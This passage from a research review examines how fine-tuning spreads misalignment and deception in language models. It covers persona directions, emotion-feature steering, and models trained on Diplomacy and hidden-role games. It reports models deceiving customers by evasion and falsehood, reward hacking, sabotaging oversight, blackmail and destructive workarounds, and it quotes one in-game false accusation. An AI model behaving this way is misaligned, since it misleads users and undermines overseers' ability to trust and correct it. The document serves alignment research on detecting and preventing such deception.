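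The results in the first and last rows are compatible because the two interventions block different things. Removing the subspace from the activations prevents the network from using it at all during training. Removing it from the gradient only stops certain weights from changing along it, and other weight changes can still produce the same activations. Edits to finished models failed too. After one such edit, Nadaf found about 97% of the persona directions back inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

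The experiment supports the idea that a representation of the speaker carries misalignment from one subject to others. But removing the representation also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was trained on, and its score for that narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. The experiment therefore doesn't show that removal blocks only the spread. The representation would be a clear counterpart of self-image if, after the removal, the model still gave the bad advice but its answers on other subjects stayed good. Nadaf could not rule out that the removal destroyed the model's ability to represent a bad character, and all the measurements come from one model.

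The method of removal also matters. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Projection stops at zero, but they argue that steering pushed the activations past zero, which gave training something to compensate for.

### Stories of villains and domination

To find out what kind of text gives rise to such features, Vetter and colleagues first searched four open models for features that could cause misalignment by themselves. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to switch an assistant into an "evil" or uncensored mode. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Steering with random features had almost no effect.

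The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the features. Stories about villains and accounts of domination and coercive control were prominent. Other features responded to a tone, such as mockery, across many subjects. This is indirect evidence that models already have characters learned in pretraining. It is indirect because the documents came from an open collection that resembles the models' undisclosed training data, and because a document can activate a feature without having helped to create it.

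Fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not reliably cause misalignment. Models trained on documents lightly edited into answers to a user gave at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case a third of the output was incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with much less incoherence. The model that reached 10.4% gave 4.0% misaligned answers when it was instead trained, with the same settings, on questions and answers based on random documents.

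Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role rather than create a new one. A villainous answer to a user shows the model a villain speaking as the assistant, which a story about a villain does not. However, the successful examples were also written by another model, so the format may not be the only cause.

### The case against a general persona

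Li and colleagues fine-tuned six open models on insecure code or bad advice and scored their answers to 822 user prompts, each of which could plausibly receive a harmful answer. For each prompt, they also measured how far the original model's activations were from the average for the training prompts. The fine-tuned models' answers tended to be less harmful when this distance was greater. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues reject the idea that the models had taken on a generally evil persona.

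We would expect this pattern from a habit rather than a complete change of self-image. The correlation may be somewhat inflated because the researchers averaged groups of similar prompts and reported the layer where it was strongest, but they saw the same trend in many layers.

Presenting the same content as code instead of advice also made misalignment about half as common on average. The researchers then compared the directions in which different datasets moved a model, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In Olmo-3.1-32B, bad medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04.

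Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model instead raised misalignment to 15.3%. If both datasets had simply strengthened the same evil persona, removing either direction should have reduced misalignment.

Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models that had only been told to be evil. Across four models, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with the evil prompt. They conclude that fine-tuning does something different from changing the persona. But the correlation with the evil prompt varied widely between models: it was −0.66 in Olmo and +0.69 in Gemma. Olmo's correlation after fine-tuning was −0.65, so the two methods produced the same pattern in that model.

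### Which findings really conflict

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Nadaf found that three harmful models had moved in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, but all three were trained on bad advice. Li and colleagues also found high similarity among models trained on bad advice. Nadaf's persona subspace does cover code, but it comes from the original model rather than the harmful ones. A model may represent a reckless programmer much as it represents a reckless doctor, yet training on insecure code may mostly change something other than that representation.

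The gradual decline with distance is also compatible with a persona that some contexts activate more than others. Dubiński and colleagues similarly found that misalignment returned in messages that resembled the training examples. Li and colleagues' results count against a complete and permanent switch of character.

Studies disagree on whether one direction explains misalignment from every dataset. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different harmful datasets converge on similar directions, but the results for insecure code contradict this as a general rule. The activation of OpenAI's toxic persona feature rose after training on bad advice and after training on insecure code, so GPT-4o may have a shared component that Olmo lacks. A shared component can also be hard to detect from cosine similarity. If two directions share a component of length 1 and each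 has its own component of length 3, with all three components orthogonal, their cosine similarity is only 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1.

That doesn't explain why removing the insecure-code direction made the medical model worse. Li and colleagues do not report removing a random direction from that model, so the change could be a general effect of disturbing the model. A good test would be to remove Nadaf's kind of persona subspace from Olmo while training it on insecure code.

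Costa and Vicente offer evidence for a different kind of change, in which the model's characters become harder to tell apart. They gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 persona descriptions and calculated how many directions the resulting activations effectively varied along:

effective dimensions = (sum of variances)² / (sum of squared variances)

Variation spread evenly over ten directions gives a value of 10, and variation along a single direction gives 1. The value was lower after training on insecure code than in the original model or after training on secure code, most clearly in the final layers. This drop could happen alongside a shift towards a darker character, so it doesn't contradict the persona studies, but it suggests that a vector for one trait captures only part of what training changes. The result comes from one training run for each kind of code.

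### Why the broad change is easier to learn

If bad examples concern only medicine, a model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and nothing else. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that models learn broad misalignment more easily than misconduct confined to one task. A simplified calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the log-odds of a bad medical answer are

z = c × a + b

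where a is a setting shared by all subjects, b affects only medicine, and c is how strongly the shared setting influences answers. A gradient step changes a in proportion to c, and this change affects z by another factor of c. The share of the change that reaches other subjects is therefore

c² / (c² + 1)

Half of the change spreads when c = 1, and 90% spreads when c = 3. The medical examples don't counteract this spread because they include no questions on other subjects. To learn the narrow version, the model would also need something in training that keeps its other answers unchanged.

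Nadaf's measurements are consistent with a large c. A small weight change along the persona directions had more effect than one along random directions, and the total curvature of the loss was about seven times as large. Flatness in the loss therefore doesn't explain why the broad change is easy. A few good examples can also undo the change. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code and almost eliminated its misaligned answers. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

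### Lying compared with other misconduct

Most of these experiments measure misalignment in general, and lying may depend on different features. In the OpenAI study, the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts. It did not increase factual errors, but a satire feature did. The models trained on reward hacking scored 0% on the main misalignment measure but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Their toxic persona feature was also more active, although nobody showed that it caused the deception.

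Other studies directly steer features related to deception. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) steered features in Llama 3.3 70B with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". The model scored 0.44 on a truthfulness benchmark with these features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) found that steering features related to secrecy and disclosure also changed deceptive behaviour.

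Language models therefore have internal representations that affect how honest they are. If these representations cause deception spillover, training a model to lie in one setting must make them more active in another. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues saw a shift of this kind after training on false answers. Researchers now need to suppress that shift during training and test whether the model still tells the lies it was trained to tell but tells fewer in other settings.

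### The search for an aversive signal that fades

A persona vector can show that a model has become more deceptive, but emotional adaptation requires a signal that restrains lying and weakens as lies accumulate. Researchers have found parts of this mechanism in separate studies.

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes how Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as it read stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions. They subtracted averages to get a vector for each emotion. The main dimension along which the vectors differed had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Strengthening the "desperate" vector increased the model's blackmail and reward hacking.

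*White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that features for guilt and shame were active when the model used improper workarounds to change files. Steering the model towards unpleasant emotions reduced its destructive actions, and steering it towards pleasant ones increased them. This is the closest result to an aversive restraint, though it concerns destructive actions rather than lies. The effect of "desperate" on Sonnet shows that unpleasant emotions do not always restrain a model.

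A guilt feature may also be active only because guilt is relevant to the scene. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Sonnet uses the same emotion vectors for itself, its users and characters in stories. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Mythos 5 represents some of its reckless actions as transgressive while taking them, so representing an act as wrong does not necessarily prevent it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that Claude's emotion vectors influence its output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as human emotions do. A counterpart of emotional adaptation would not need to have all of those effects.

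Restoring some of the safety features that Vetter and colleagues saw weaken improves behaviour. Strengthening a feature for statements about the assistant's role cut misalignment in a Llama model from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut it from 27.5% to 1.3%, though such a feature is unlikely to be a counterpart of guilt.

No published study appears to have tracked an aversive signal through repeated lying. Researchers could start by comparing a model's activations when it lies for gain and when it answers the same questions truthfully. The difference might only register that a statement is false, so they would need to check that strengthening it makes lies rarer and weakening it makes them more common. They could then train the model to lie, save checkpoints along the way, and have every checkpoint read the same lies and truths. The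 signal at each checkpoint would be:

signal = (average for lies − average for truths) / spread on unrelated text

Using the same lies keeps their size constant, much as Garrett and colleagues adjusted the amygdala response for the size of each lie. Researchers would also have to search for the direction again at each checkpoint, in case the signal had moved rather than faded.

A fall in the signal could still come from the pressure of training rather than from repetition. To separate the two, researchers could fine-tune two copies of the model until they lied equally often, one on a few lies at a high learning rate and the other on many lies at a low one. The signal should be weaker in the copy trained on more lies if repetition weakens it, and about the same in both if only the pressure of training does. Rewarding lies and truths equally would not settle the question, because the weights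 would stay the same.

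## Agents trained to play Diplomacy and hidden-role games

Diplomacy and Werewolf both reward players who deceive well, but they differ in how much choice a player has about whether to deceive. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for a majority of the 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They negotiate privately in pairs, and their agreements are not binding, as *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) explains. A player can promise to leave a neighbour alone and then invade, but can also do well while keeping most promises, because alliances depend on trust.

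In Werewolf, players draw cards to determine who has to deceive the others. The other players will vote out a werewolf who confesses, so even a scrupulously honest person lies after drawing a werewolf card. The version that He and colleagues used has two werewolves and four villagers. Each night the werewolves choose a player to kill, and a villager called the Seer learns whether one player is a werewolf.

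### Predictions for a model rewarded for winning

If rewarding a model for winning these games builds a habit, then outside the games the model should repeat the kinds of lie that won, mostly in conversations that resemble the game. A model that has often denied being a werewolf might deny having deleted a file, but it should be no more likely to invent a citation. This would match the human evidence, in which students showed lasting improvement only at the lies they had practised.

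If the model undergoes something like emotional adaptation, its lies should get bolder as training goes on, even in positions where a bold lie wins no more often than a modest one. After training, it should also be less restrained about self-serving lies of any kind. If the model's self-image changes, dishonesty should appear in conversations unrelated to the game, along with other traits of a deceiver. If the model treats deception as part of a role, it should deceive more in the game but remain as honest as before outside it.

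If a model is as honest after the game as before, though, the result is hard to interpret. The same would happen if the model only followed incentives, or if training had never strengthened its lying. A lack of spillover is informative only if the model learned to deceive in the game.

### Cicero

Meta's Cicero, released in 2022, was the first AI agent to play Diplomacy at a human level. Across 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, according to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022).

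Meta describes a system with two connected parts. A planning engine used the board and the conversation so far to predict what the other players would do and to choose moves. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on more than 40,000 human games, wrote the messages. The developers used software to label the messages in those games with the moves the players sending them were planning, so the model learned to write messages that fitted a given plan.

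Cicero wrote each message from the moves it planned at that moment and never drew up a false plan to write from. This ruled out one common kind of lie, in which a player who intends to attack Belgium promises not to. Cicero could still change its plan after sending a message, and then its moves would no longer match what it had said.

According to the online essay *We need to talk about Cicero*, Park and colleagues later reported in a survey of AI deception that Cicero had deceived other players several times, despite what its developers called honesty conditioning. Meta's original article had not flagged any of these cases.

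Whether a broken promise was a deception depends partly on when the plan changed. Suppose Cicero promises to support an ally, recalculates, and attacks the ally instead. The promise matched the plan when Cicero wrote it, so Cicero did not write it to mislead the ally. Cicero's silence afterwards is harder to excuse, because the ally is still relying on the promise and the attack may succeed only because of that.

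*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) looked for deception by comparing Cicero's messages with its moves. This comparison finds broken promises, but it cannot distinguish a lie from a change of plan without a record of the plan behind each message. The paper also found that removing some of Cicero's ability to communicate did not make it play worse, which suggests that it won more through planning than through communication.

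Cicero cannot provide evidence about spillover. Its language model wrote only Diplomacy messages, so there was no other kind of conversation in which its honesty could have changed.

### A general-purpose model trained on Diplomacy

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B, a model that can also hold ordinary conversations, to play Diplomacy. The model earned a point for each supply centre it gained and lost a point for each one it lost. It also earned a small bonus for holding more centres than it started with, and 0.02 points for each message it sent while players were planning moves. They applied no penalty for drifting from the original model, and no part of the reward depended on honesty.

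They then searched a successful run of 25 training steps for changes in behaviour. The model increasingly wrote as Napoleon or an emperor, with royal titles. Language-model judges were 47 percentage points better at telling excerpts from late in the run from early ones when they knew about this pattern. Rewarding the model for territory had therefore strengthened a character that nobody asked for. But an emperor suits a game about conquering Europe, and the researchers did not check whether the character appeared in other conversations.

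The model also learned to send duplicate messages, as expected when each message earned points. More surprisingly, it began to write duplicate entries in its private diary, though these earned nothing. Habit predicts this kind of small spillover from a rewarded act to a similar unrewarded one.

The evidence on deception is inconclusive. A language model that read summaries of the games suggested that deception had increased during training. When volunteers knew this hypothesis, they correctly identified which of two excerpts came from later in training 25% of the time, 23 percentage points less often than when they didn't. However, each excerpt was 250 tokens long, which is rarely enough to contain both a promise and its betrayal, and the study collected only about 15 responses per hypothesis.

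It would be better to compare promises with later actions, as *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) did for models not trained on the game. Gemini-2.5-Flash broke its promises least often and Kimi-K2 most often, with no clear relationship to model size. Applying the same measure to versions of one model saved during training would show whether rewarding wins increases betrayal.

Duffy (2026), in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*, reports that Qwen3-235B improved on benchmarks of customer support and industrial operations after training on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy. It also improved by more than 10% on other games, including Hanabi and Wordle. Duffy runs the company that did the training and co-wrote the study by Yan and colleagues.

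No published experiment appears to have tested whether a Diplomacy-trained model is less honest outside the game. A good first test would be to run the customer support refund experiment described earlier on the same model before and after Diplomacy training.

### Hidden-role games and assistant dialogues

He et al. ran such a comparison for hidden-role games, training Qwen3-4B on Werewolf and two word games, Undercover and Insider. In Undercover, two players hold a different word from everyone else, such as "lawn mower" instead of "vacuum cleaner", and must avoid standing out. In Insider, one player secretly knows the word the others are trying to guess.

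The model first imitated the winning side's turns from 292 games played by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B. During reinforcement learning, it played one seat alongside frozen copies of itself, always against Gemma-3-27B. A penalty discouraged it from drifting far from the imitation-trained version.

The model's win rate on the three training games rose from 33% to 57% after imitation and to 81% after 180 steps of reinforcement learning. On three games it had not trained on, its win rates at the same stages were 39%, 40% and 54%. After 240 steps it won 86% of the training games but only 45% of the new ones, so it had begun to overfit.

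The table shows how the model deceived at each stage. The first three rows come from 290 dialogues in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. The other rows describe how the model played on the hidden side, such as the werewolves, across all six games.

| Measure | Untrained | After imitation | 180 steps | 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues: truthful | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |
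| Dialogues: partial lie (concealing or equivocating) | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Dialogues: outright falsehood | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |
| Games: accuses a player it knows is innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Games: states a game fact it knows is false | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Games: wins against the training opponent | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
| Games: wins against a new opponent | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |

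Imitation made the model more honest in the dialogues, although some of the turns it copied came from successful deceivers. The untrained model told customers there were no known issues with a product, while the imitation-trained one admitted that product model A had a faulty zipper. The trained model's replies were also about half as long, so it may have picked up a plainer style from the models it copied.

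Reinforcement learning then changed the form of deception in both settings. In the games, the model made fewer checkable false statements and more accusations that other players could not verify. Playing a spy in the game Resistance, it said of a loyal player, "Robert's consistent push for himself is very suspicious." In the dialogues, it replaced falsehoods with evasion. The measured fall in false statements in the games overstates the real one because it excludes Undercover. In that game, the hidden player often described the other side's word as its own, and did so in half of its speeches after 180 steps.

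#### Habit and emotional adaptation

A general preference for statements that are hard to disprove seems to have spread from the game to the customer dialogues. A narrow habit doesn't explain the dialogues well, because the lie that training strengthened most was accusing an innocent player, and an assistant talking to one customer has nobody to accuse. This spread goes further than the practice effect in people.

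Another possibility is that the model concealed more just because it said less. After reinforcement learning, it took no action on about 4% of its turns in the dialogues, compared with 0.1% before. Comparing replies of similar length would help to separate this from a learned strategy of evasion.

There is no sign of emotional adaptation. Lies of fact became rarer with practice, and white lies fell from 10% of speeches after imitation to 3% after 240 steps. False accusations became more common, but the reward for winning can explain that. The researchers did not measure whether any restraint on lying inside the network had weakened.

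#### Self-image and role

If the model had shifted towards a deceiver's self-image, truthful answers should have become rarer in the dialogues. Their share fell from 26.2% after imitation to 23.9% after 240 steps, but the difference was not statistically significant. If we treat the two sets of dialogues as independent samples, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 5, which rules out a large change of character but not a modest one.

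The training also gave the model practice at honesty. On the villagers' side, it won by sharing information and coordinating votes. The share of its speeches as the Seer that revealed what it had learned rose from 35% to 63% after 180 steps. Rewarding openness on one side could have cancelled out the effect of rewarding deceit on the other. To test this, researchers could train one copy only on the hidden side and another only on the villagers' side, then give both the same dialogues.

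The results are compatible with role framing, which predicts stable honesty outside the game, but they support it only weakly because the model had not become a better deceiver in general. Reinforcement learning did not improve its results on the hidden side against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent it had never faced, although its win rate against the same opponent on the majority side rose from 41% to 57%.

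Some of the hidden side's tricks seem to have exploited weaknesses specific to Gemma. One was to blend in by repeating what opponents had just said. This rose from 2% of speeches to 45% after 120 steps, then fell back to 3%. In one game of Chameleon, where the hidden player does not know the secret word, the model copied another player's clue and accusation, and the group voted out an innocent player. A model that learned to exploit one opponent's weaknesses has learned less that it could use to deceive a customer.

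The gains in win rate also appeared in models with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, but the dialogue results come only from Qwen3-4B. Language models did nearly all the judging. GPT-6-Luna both played the customer and scored the dialogues, so how it classifies partial lies affects the main result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the speeches in the games. The researchers read 40 of its labels and agreed with all 16 that concerned false accusations or white lies, but they did not run a human evaluation.

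### When winning does not teach lying

Rewarding a model for winning does not always make it a better player. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave models a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss in six hidden-role games. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, where a hidden evil team tries to sabotage missions, it rose only from about 0.23 to 0.39. The clearest success was Secret Hitler, where the average reward ended at about 0.63.

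Narrower rewards worked better. Rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for working out hidden teams from Avalon transcripts raised its accuracy from about 55% to 78%. In Werewolf, its accuracy at identifying the wolves rose from 46% to 65%. Models could also learn to steer votes, but this depended more on rewarding that specific effect.

This matters for spillover because the result of a game is a poor guide to how well a player lied. A werewolf's result can also depend on a teammate's mistake or a quarrel among the villagers. Much of the skill in these games is also in detecting lies rather than telling them. A model rewarded only for winning might therefore improve without becoming any more willing to lie.

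He and colleagues obtained large gains by training on wins and losses, perhaps because their model had first imitated competent play. For testing spillover, rewarding a model for changing votes as a werewolf would be more informative than either approach, because the reward would depend more directly on whether each deception succeeded.

### Deception without game training

Most research on deception in games tests models that were not trained on the game, so it measures how willing they already are to deceive. In the game of four rooms by Casey and colleagues, the informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of runs without being told to. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. These figures use a broad definition of deception that includes staying silent about the bad room. Agents were also told to maximise their score, and the informed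 agent was told that its knowledge was secret.

Adding one sentence informing every agent that one of them had been told which room was bad sharply reduced deception in six of the eight models. The rate fell from 90% to 0% in GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% in Claude Opus 5. But the number of runs with false statements about a room or the agent's own knowledge rose from one to 42, and in 39 of those the informed agent denied its knowledge when asked. The informed agent has to either admit what it knows or lie, because silence is less useful once others start asking questions.

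The gpt-5-mini agents competing for resources in the simulation in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* showed a similar preference for indirect deception. They made many false announcements even without permission to lie, but in at most about 2% of announcements did they promise peace and then attack. More often they threatened an attack that never came, or named one target and struck another. Some of these mismatches may be changes of plan, as with Cicero, because the study compared each announcement with the agent's move on the next turn.

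In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 games in which two impostors try to kill five crewmates without being caught. They gave 18 models only the rules. Reasoning models, which had been trained with reinforcement learning on other tasks, were much better at deceiving than the rest but no better at detecting deception. This might mean that training on tasks such as mathematics also improves deception, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

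In most hidden-role games, the model can't choose whether to be a deceiver. In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) let players secretly choose whether to cooperate or sabotage, in settings that included a hospital and a lending office. All 12 models they tested were willing to act unethically and lie about it. The paper argues that familiar games create a "magic circle" in which ordinary norms do not apply, so a model's behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

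None of these experiments can show spillover, because playing the games did not change the models' weights. Differences between models don't show it either, since nobody knows which parts of their training caused them.

#### What games and ordinary honesty have in common

There is evidence, however, that deception in games and dishonesty elsewhere depend on some of the same mechanisms inside a network. Casey and colleagues tested two methods that researchers, including some of their own team, had developed to make models report honestly on themselves. Without either method, Qwen3.6-27B was deceptive in 86% of runs. Steering its activations towards honesty reduced this to 0% at the strongest setting, and training it to stay honest under adversarial pressure reduced it to 6%.

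Under the approximation given earlier, the overlap between two settings is the same in both directions. If training a model to be honest about itself makes it more honest in a game, then rewarding lies in the game should make it less honest about itself. That holds only for small updates to the same model. Adversarial training is also designed to produce honesty that generalises, whereas rewards for winning are not designed to generalise. Still, the result makes it less plausible that a model's behaviour in games is separate from the rest of its behaviour.

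Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that probes, a type of classifier, could detect deception in Among Us with high accuracy after training on data from outside the game, such as answers from a model told to pretend to be dishonest. But deception and the impostor role nearly always occurred together, so the probes may have been detecting the role instead.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tells of a Lying Machine* that a werewolf in the game Werewolf can say something true and a villager can be wrong, so differences between their speeches are not necessarily signs of lying. To separate the effects of lying from those of the player's role, researchers could compare true and false statements by the same impostor.

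### Predictions that would separate the mechanisms

The choice of game can help distinguish the four mechanisms. The predictions below assume that the compared groups told the same number of lies in training and earned the same total reward for them. Researchers would then test honesty in new conversations that do not mention a game.

| Comparison | Habit | Emotional adaptation | Self-image | Role framing |
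|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy or Werewolf | Broken promises after Diplomacy, false denials after Werewolf | Same after both | More dishonesty of every kind after Diplomacy | Little after either, least after Werewolf |
| One game or many | Many games affect more kinds of conversation | No difference | More dishonesty after many games | Less after many games |
| Human or AI opponents | More lies to users after human opponents | No difference, unless the restraint responds to harming people | More after human opponents who had not agreed to the game | No difference if all opponents agreed |
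| Role labels kept or removed | Any fixed label limits the spread | No difference | More spread without labels | Only a label that explains the lie limits the spread |

A broken promise in Diplomacy is stronger evidence about character than a denial in Werewolf, because an honest player could often have kept the promise. If deception spills over through self-image, training on Diplomacy should therefore lead to more general dishonesty than training on Werewolf. If it spills over through habit, the two games should lead to different kinds of lie. An assistant trained on Diplomacy might promise a colleague a report and not deliver it, while one trained on Werewolf might blame someone else for its own mistake.

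Training on several games rather than one could make lying either more or less likely to spread beyond them. Lies in ten different games are stronger evidence that someone lies readily than the same number of lies in one game. But the rules of all ten games allow lying, and a model that learns this shared feature should become better at keeping its lies inside games. If it only recognises familiar wording, variety could weaken the boundary, as it did when Riché and Warncke varied the wording of an inoculation prompt. He et al. trained on three games together, so their results can't show which effect variety has.

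**Human or AI opponents.** Lies that work on people are more likely to work on users than lies that work on AI opponents. Hidden-side skill learned against Gemma did not transfer to another opponent, which suggests that the choice between human and AI opponents could make a large difference. To separate skill from willingness, researchers could train two copies of a model against the same AI opponents and tell only one copy that they are people. Both copies would face equally gullible opponents, so any later difference in honesty would come from what the model represented about them.

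Renaming the teams isn't enough to remove a role. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), all 38 models lied at least once when the teams were Fascists and Liberals, and so did all six models that played with the teams renamed snails and slugs. The rules still gave them a reason to deceive. The label can also affect speech by itself. When Cui and colleagues told models that they were werewolves but should speak as villagers, the models' language became more certain and more emphatic.

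A direct test would be to fine-tune three copies of a model on the same werewolf speeches. The first copy would see the role card and the rules, the second would see neither, and the third would see an irrelevant sentence instead, such as a fact about Venus. If the irrelevant sentence limited dishonesty elsewhere as much as the role card and rules did, the model would have learned only where lying occurs. If the role card and rules limited it more, that would be evidence that the model had taken account of why the player was lying.
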